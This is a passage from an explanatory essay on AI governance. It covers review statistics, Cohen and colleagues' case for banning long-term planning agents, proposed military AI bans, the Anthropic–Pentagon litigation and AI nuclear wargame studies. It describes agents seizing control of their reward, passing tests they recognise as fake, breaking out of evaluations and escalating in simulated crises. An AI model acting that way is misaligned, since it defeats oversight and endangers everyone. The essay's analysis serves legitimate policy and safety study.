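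Proving that a review is this good would be harder still, because nobody has enough systems known to be dangerous to test it on. Under the rule statisticians use for side effects in drug trials, a regulator would have to try its review on about 6,000 such systems and catch every one to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 2,000.

The regulator can always miss fewer dangerous systems by refusing more safe ones, and how far it should go depends on what is at stake. Even with the better review, 1 approved system in 442 is dangerous, so approving a system that has passed makes sense only if the harm from a dangerous one is less than 441 times the benefit of a safe one. Extinction would far exceed that limit, so if these numbers were right and the dangerous systems could kill everyone, the regulator should refuse all 1,000 systems.

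The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of applications are dangerous. For a model well below the dangerous level, the true share might be one in a million, and an ordinary review would be enough. If only a handful of companies were above the threshold, there would also be far fewer applications, which would help with staffing. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's full-time work to review one safety case. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take one person more than 330 years.

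### The argument for refusing some systems outright

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that for some systems, no review would detect a problem. The *Science* article, which Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell co-wrote, concerns long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they predict will best serve a goal over a long period.

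The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. People control the reward and can withhold it, so an agent that planned much better than humans might get more by seizing control of the reward than by doing what people wanted. It would then have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

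Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, that such an agent would always have some use for more energy and resources because the chance of interruption never falls to zero. Human extinction would be a likely side effect, he said. He assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at working out how the world works, and that it seeks information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. He also assumes that it doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward would benefit it, that trying this wouldn't have large downsides, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen doesn't claim that every agent would meet these conditions or that people are likely to build one that does.

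The argument about testing then takes four steps:

1. To find out whether an agent would take control of its overseers, testers have to give it either a real opportunity or a fake one.
2. If the opportunity is real, a dangerous agent may take it and succeed, so the test itself could be the disaster.
3. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent will see through it and behave well, because only agents that pass get released.
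4. Safe and dangerous agents therefore both pass, and the result tells the regulator nothing.

Cohen expects tricks to work until an agent recognises them. He says we could have years of successful tests and hundreds of papers and still learn nothing about agents that know they are being tested. It may also be hard to ensure that an opportunity is fake. Verma (2026) notes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, and that there was also an incident during an internal test at OpenAI that summer.

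Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this sort and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban as researchers learned to make such agents safe. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he thinks better imitation makes a system more like a person and doesn't make its actions radically superhuman.

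The ban would also allow other designs. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with one person and pursues only the reward it gets during that session. The session ends before the door opens, so influencing the outside world would not increase the agent's reward. He admits this would be inconvenient for many businesses, which want agents that can act quickly in the world.

### Objections to the argument

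Critics can doubt that trained models resemble the agent in the argument. Humans learn partly from rewards, yet many of us would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that fed us pleasant experiences. Cohen agrees that his assumption about tampering is much less plausible for people than for reinforcement learners, and says that we don't understand the brain well enough to know why. A future model might therefore differ in the same way that humans do. This possibility weakens the prediction of disaster, but it does less to help a developer who must show that a model is safe before getting a licence.

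The boundary of the ban is also hard to draw. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning, and thought their strength came mostly from imitation. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then, so the exemption for imitators would cover few of today's leading models. He suggests setting the boundary with a list of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the computing resources needed to reach them, and accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems. Such estimates go out of date as training becomes more efficient. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. This is a more direct measure of danger, but a regulator can observe those actions only after someone has built the agent.

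According to Cohen, many academics answer that they don't deal in speculation or that other problems worry them more. Neither reply shows an error in the argument. A better objection is that capability grows gradually, so some agents should try to take over and fail before any can fool every test and succeed. Everyone would learn of the danger from those failures, and researchers could study them.

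That is plausible, and the attack on the matplotlib volunteer may be an early warning of this sort. But if developers train the visible misbehaviour away, they might remove the cause or, as in Google's accidental experiment, mostly teach the model not to mention it. Early failures are useful only if developers leave some of the evidence alone and stop when they can't explain it.

### The case for testing

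Imperfect testing is still worth doing because it catches ordinary faults. Some models also fail even when they recognise the test. Gemini, for example, will misbehave in scenarios it recognises as fictional. The outright ban that Cohen and colleagues want would also involve testing, because someone would have to determine which systems are capable enough to fall under it.

Gradual release adds evidence from real use. A developer can give a model to a few vetted customers, watch what happens, and then widen access. This works well against misuse and against faults that first show up as small mistakes. It is much less reassuring about loss of control, because the harm from an escaped system wouldn't stay with the first users, as it mostly does with the volunteers in a drug trial. A model with a hidden goal could also wait for wider access. But the developer might retrain or replace it in the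 meantime, so some dangerous models might act early and reveal the danger.

Monitoring after release gives the authorities another chance to catch a mistake. If it independently detected 90% of the dangerous systems that got through, an average of 0.2 of the 2 bad approvals in the example would remain undetected. But if 14 systems got through because they behave well when watched, they may also behave well during monitoring. Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

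The best hope of escaping Cohen's dilemma is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A model can behave well in a test while its internal activity shows that it has recognised the test, and the steering experiments on Claude already make use of this. With good enough tools, a regulator might be able to distinguish a safe agent from one waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, without giving either a real opportunity.

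A regulator could measure how often the tool misses a dangerous model. One team would train models with hidden dangerous goals, and another would use the tool to look for those goals without knowing which models had them. Nobody can get this miss rate from a model passing its tests. But planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Developers would also have to avoid training models against the tool, or the models might learn to hide their goals from it too. Even then, showing with any confidence that the tool misses only 1 dangerous model in 2,000 would take thousands of models with planted goals, so a regulator would also need researchers to explain why the tool works and when it would fail.

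## What a ban on military use would forbid

Even with excellent tests, a regulator can judge only the systems that developers have to submit, and governments often exempt their own armed forces from the rules they make for companies. Some proposals therefore add outright bans on military uses of AI. A ban must state clearly what it forbids, though it doesn't require anyone to test a model. People who call for a ban may mean any of five rules, and an army could obey one while doing most of what the others forbid.

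### Five possible bans

A ban on autonomous weapons would forbid any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ban would apply to what a weapon does, regardless of the software it uses. Read literally, it would even cover a landmine, which has no computer and explodes when someone steps on it.

A ban on AI in targeting decisions would also forbid software that recommends whom or what to attack, even if a person makes the final choice. Deciding where targeting begins is difficult. Suppose one program translates an intercepted phone call, another marks trucks in a satellite picture, and a third uses both results to list ten likely missile launchers. The ban would clearly cover the third program. But a mistake in the translation could also send a missile to the wrong place, though few people would call translation a targeting decision.

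A narrow ban on AI in nuclear command would only stop AI from ordering a launch, a decision that several nuclear-armed states have already said people should keep. A wider ban would also keep AI out of early-warning systems and out of the advice a president hears in the few minutes before deciding whether to launch.

A ban on all military use of frontier models would apply whatever the task. An army could not use a leading model to pick targets, translate documents or schedule repairs. The ban would not cover a small program trained only to recognise tanks, although that program could guide an autonomous weapon. The United States would have to give up a lot, because its defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

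The last possibility is a ban on military development of superintelligence. If companies may not build a superintelligence because nobody knows how to control one, the same reason applies to a defence ministry's laboratory. An army could obey this ban and still use thousands of autonomous weapons, and a government that renounced all autonomous weapons could still run a secret superintelligence project.

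### Four hard cases

Many warships carry a rapid-fire gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, a radar detects an approaching object, a computer checks its speed and course against preset rules, and the gun fires if they match. A person decides when to switch the system on but doesn't approve each shot. There is little time for approval, because a missile detected 6 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second will hit the ship in 20 seconds.

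This gun is an autonomous weapon under the literal definition, but few governments would sign a treaty that banned it from their ships. A treaty could exempt weapons that can fire only at missiles and other uncrewed objects. This would be safer than exempting all defensive weapons, which could cover far more, because armies describe many weapons as defensive and a gun that can hit a missile may also be able to hit a small boat with people on board.

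The next case is a drone whose operator chooses a vehicle on a screen. When the drone is 500 metres away, the enemy jams its radio link, and software steers it the rest of the way. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones of this kind. A person chose the target, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But at 25 metres a second the last stretch takes 20 seconds, and if an ambulance stops beside the vehicle in that time, the operator can't call off the attack. If a drone loses sight of the vehicle and picks another that looks similar, it has selected a target itself, and the ban applies. A drone that can switch targets this way might differ from the first only in a software setting.

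The drone's designers could make it fail-safe for bystanders by having it give up the attack whenever it loses the link. The enemy could then stop every such drone with a jammer. Armies therefore have a strong reason to prefer the fail-open version.

A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to software that ranks targets if an officer approves each attack. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can get through 180 an hour, but can check little beyond what the software displays. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, 18 of those 180 are mistakes. A rule could require ten minutes of independent checking for each target, but the officer would then get through only six an hour, and the army would lose most of the speed it bought the software for.

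Finally, an AI agent might defend a military computer network. If it only disconnects machines that an intruder has taken over, hardly anyone would want to ban it. But it might also break into the computer the attack seems to come from, which could belong to a hospital that the attacker hacked first. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover the agent only if the treaty counted software as a weapon.

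| Would the ban apply? | Autonomous weapons | AI in targeting decisions | All military use of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, unless the treaty exempts it | Only if preset rules count as AI | No |
| Drone that loses its radio link | Only if it can choose a new target | Only if it can choose a new target | No, if it runs a small program of its own |
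| Software that ranks targets | No | Yes | Only if it runs on a frontier model |
| Cyber-defence agent | Only if software counts as a weapon | Only if it chooses computers to attack | Only if it runs on a frontier model |

A ban on AI in nuclear command would apply to these systems only if they had a role in nuclear forces, and a ban on developing superintelligence would not apply to any of them.

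### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Campaigners have used the phrase since 2013, but no treaty defines it. It usually means a person understands how the weapon will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and has the time and means to stop it. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

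This standard handles the hard cases better than asking whether a person pressed a button. The officer with 20 seconds per target presses the button every time but has little meaningful control. The warship's crew doesn't approve individual shots, but it decides where and when the gun is active, knows that the gun fires only at objects that behave like missiles, and can switch it off.

The standard is vague, however. Governments that agree on the phrase may disagree about whether 20 seconds is enough, and a court would have trouble convicting a commander for giving officers too little time. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has put forward a more precise position since 2021. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

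1. those whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
2. those that apply force against people.

The ban would restrict all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles, and only where civilians aren't present. The user would have to limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. People would also have to supervise it and be able to intervene in time.

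Under these rules, a navy could keep its missile-defence gun if it followed the restrictions. A drone that searches a town for soldiers would be illegal, however accurate it was. An autonomous weapon run by a frontier model would probably be illegal too, because even the model's developers can't fully predict what it will do.

Critics of the Red Cross position argue that a machine might sometimes kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would, so a ban on using machines to target people could lead to more civilian deaths. That could be true of a particular weapon in a particular place. But an army would have to show this in conditions that resemble combat, with an enemy trying to fool the sensors, rather than only on a test range.

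### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The legal news service Jurist reports that the delegates failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "international instrument". Governments will decide only after the drafting is over whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

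The United States preferred voluntary norms to prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Those laws do apply. Whatever the weapon, a commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Most governments at the conference replied that these laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The laws rely on a person to judge each attack. If software makes that judgement, it is unclear whether the commander, the operator or the programmer is responsible for a mistake.

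Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to get a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban, and these states could still disagree about what to prohibit. More states, 163 in all, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, but General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

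The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In the terms used for AI laws, the procedure is fail-open, because the weapons' legal status does not change if the talks break down. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

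The advantage of consensus is that any protocol it does produce will have the consent of the major military powers. States that are tired of waiting could negotiate elsewhere and decide by majority vote, as they did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave. An autonomous weapons treaty without the leading military powers would likewise bind mostly states that are unlikely to build the most advanced systems, and some of those might leave if war came close.

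Even if the Geneva talks succeeded completely, they would produce only one of the five bans. They do not cover the development of superintelligence, and software that ranks targets for a human could stay legal unless the drafters set a strict standard of human control.

### Military exemptions in existing rules

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army still has to follow the Act for its civilian sales. But if a laboratory built a frontier model only for an army, the Act would give the European Commission no power over it, regardless of how much compute the laboratory used.

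A treaty or civilian law that exempts military use leaves the armed forces to regulate themselves. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before development begins, and again before troops receive it.

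This approval requirement is fail-safe because a weapon can't go ahead without review. But the Pentagon both applies for approval and grants it. "Appropriate" is also weaker than "meaningful", since in some situations the appropriate level of judgement about an individual target might be none. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, including the missile-defence gun, and it doesn't apply to cyber operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

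### What Anthropic refused

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the American military could use its AI model, Claude. It had given the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

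The limits were also narrow, since Claude could help choose targets as long as people made the decisions. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude was involved, but that such a use would not have violated the company's limits. A ban on AI in targeting decisions would have forbidden that use.

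In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, government agencies can lawfully obtain many scraps of information about people, and an AI could combine them into a detailed profile of each person in the country.

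Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The label normally only lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive computer systems. Congress created it in 2010 out of fear that foreign powers would tamper with equipment.

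Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also kept its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon can loosen that kind of limit by changing its policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

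### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A district court in California considered the 2010 law and the orders to other agencies and contractors. A challenge under the broader 2018 law had to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocks the government's measures while the case continues |
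| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the label under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Rules that the government's main measures were unlawful and sets aside the label under the 2010 law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

The spring rulings were provisional. After Judge Rita Lin's decision in March, the D.C. Circuit judges were "far more sympathetic to the government", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and decided for the government. Their order left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

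In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had violated the right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, written after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government's own conduct also undermined its case. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision to label Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". Other agencies were later reported to be using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

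The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite result in September, partly because the 2018 law has a wider definition. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It accepted that Anthropic has no secret switch but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the old version forever.

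The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found that the motive was the company's views on regulation. Both rulings can stand despite this disagreement, because the judges had "no quarrel" with her reading of the 2010 law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her objection is serious because, under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that insists on a safety limit might count as a security risk. In October, seventeen former officials similarly warned in a legal brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

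Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government may not enforce the label under the 2010 law, but the label under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

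In early March, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. That deadline passed at the start of September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, which helps the military find targets. Even if Anthropic won in court, that wouldn't bring Claude back, because the Pentagon is free to choose its own suppliers.

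### Should a company be able to set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company that can forbid uses Congress has allowed is making military policy without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president, and their representatives can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier with different politics could write a ban on helping a particular ally into its terms, and the armed forces might discover the restriction during a crisis.

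The Pentagon also argues that commanders can't stop to interpret a contract during a battle. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports, this was the January operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Even so, a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object next time, particularly when replacing it takes more than six months.

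Two D.C. Circuit judges raised a related concern at the hearing in May. Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Unpredictability is therefore as much a reason to exclude Claude's replacement as to exclude Claude, and it supports Anthropic's claim that such models aren't ready to control weapons.

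Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic answers that it was describing the limits of its product. A manufacturer that builds a lorry to carry ten tonnes can refuse to certify it for twenty, and the army can buy a different lorry. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, the company never had a veto, because the Pentagon could always switch. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability, but less well for surveillance, where the company also feared what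 Claude would make possible if it did the job well.

Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but they disagree about whether it may also punish a company that refuses its terms. Anthropic has the better argument, because the democratic case for ignoring a supplier's limits doesn't require cutting that supplier off from other military contractors. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). If the ruling stands, other companies will be more reluctant to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

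But a supplier's contract is a very weak way to hold a government to a ban. The company can't see whether the armed forces are obeying it, and a competitor can replace the company within hours. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. All the leading developers would have to refuse together, and keep refusing while the government threatened to compel them. Even then, the government could train its own models or use open-weight ones.

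The Pentagon's democratic argument supports legislation as a stronger safeguard, because Congress is elected too. The "all lawful uses" standard rules out dangerous uses only if the law forbids them. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the Pentagon can change the reviews. Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, forbid spending on the weapons it wants to ban, and remove the power to waive the rules in an emergency. It would still depend on the Pentagon for most of its information about secret programmes. Judges might also hesitate to intervene during a war, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

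## Whether keeping AI out of weapons and nuclear command would make extinction less likely

Even if every army obeyed them, bans on military AI would prevent extinction only if military AI could help cause it. Banning autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command would mainly reduce the danger of war between states. A ban on all military use of frontier models would also stop an army's biologists from using one to design a pathogen. RAND's team thought a pathogen was a more plausible way to kill everyone than nuclear weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. A ban on military superintelligence is meant to prevent humans from losing control of AI. None of these bans would do much about gradual disempowerment, which would happen mostly in civilian life.

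### From faster decisions to the last survivors

The usual argument for keeping AI out of weapons and nuclear command concerns nuclear war. It has five steps:

1. AI speeds up military decisions.
2. Fast or automated decisions turn a crisis into a major war.
3. The war becomes a large nuclear exchange.
4. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and famine spreads around the world.
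5. Nobody survives.

There is good evidence that AI is speeding up military decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes American, Chinese and Russian forces racing to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president already has only minutes to decide. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), armed forces take years to absorb new technology, which gives governments some time to agree on limits.

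Automated escalation is plausible but less certain. If a swarm of autonomous drones destroyed a country's air-defence radars, including one also used to detect nuclear missiles, the country might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. A human planner might have spared that radar, or might have made the same mistake. Software that only gives advice could also contribute to escalation, because people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias).

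A major war between nuclear powers might end without the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting ended within days without a nuclear attack. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though there have been some close calls. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

The severity of the famine would depend on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by starvation. Other researchers think such estimates assume too much smoke. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the smoke would rise high enough to last for years.

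The step from famine to extinction is by far the weakest. Even in Xia's worst case, more than a billion people survive, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand might still feed themselves. RAND's team also expected some people to survive unless something else, such as an engineered pathogen, killed them.

The argument is therefore much stronger as a case for preventing catastrophe than for preventing extinction. Suppose military AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, and that one such war in 1,000 kills everyone. Military AI would then add 250 million expected deaths but only a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. Preventing those deaths would be reason enough for a ban, but someone who cares only about extinction would probably have more urgent priorities.

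### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

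Petrov knew things the warning system did not take into account, including how a nuclear war would probably begin. A modern AI model could have that knowledge too and might also conclude that the alarm was false. But its designers would have to prepare it for false alarms whose causes they hadn't foreseen, as the Soviet designers hadn't foreseen sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov can't be given sole credit for preventing a war, because he couldn't launch anything and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from the radar. Another officer might also have passed the warning on as real, so having a person in the job doesn't guarantee that a false alarm will be caught. Still, a ban would have to cover judging warnings, which was Petrov's job. A rule that reserves only the launch decision for humans would let a computer replace him.

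### Crisis games played by AI models

Researchers can't observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put models into simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play all eight invented countries in each simulation. They tested five models from 2023 in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one.

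All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a simulation. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely used them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and one of its written justifications was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long obsolete, but the experiment showed that models could differ greatly from one another and escalate suddenly.

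That experiment had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models. The experts, in 48 teams, played a game in which they advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The models played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

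GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. The models barely changed their choices when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, it fired on Chinese vessels more often, possibly because protecting American lives came first on the list.

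*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and started them in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

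At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

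### What the games can show

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory, and a side that gains enough wins, so a player can win with a nuclear strike. The accident rule also makes accidents common. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65%. We therefore can't infer from the 95% figure how often real crises involving AI would turn nuclear.

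Small samples can also miss rare disasters. GPT-4 launched no nuclear weapons in Rivera's 30 runs, but a model that launched them in one run out of ten would still have about a 4% chance of launching none in 30 runs. An armed force would need a failure rate far lower than one in ten.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In a real crisis, leaders have other advisers, can telephone the enemy, and fear for their families. The games are more useful as a warning about AI advice. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A model might list a concession like that among the options, but if it always ranked concessions last, a hurried president might never consider them.

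### What the nuclear powers have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some commitment to human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Association's list doesn't include Israel or North Korea.

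Small differences in wording matter, because some promises cover only the launch and others also cover the information behind it.

| Commitment | What must involve a human | Would it protect a job like Petrov's? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's nuclear policy review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probably |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
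| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| Trump administration report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probably |
| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026 | Major military actions | Unclear |

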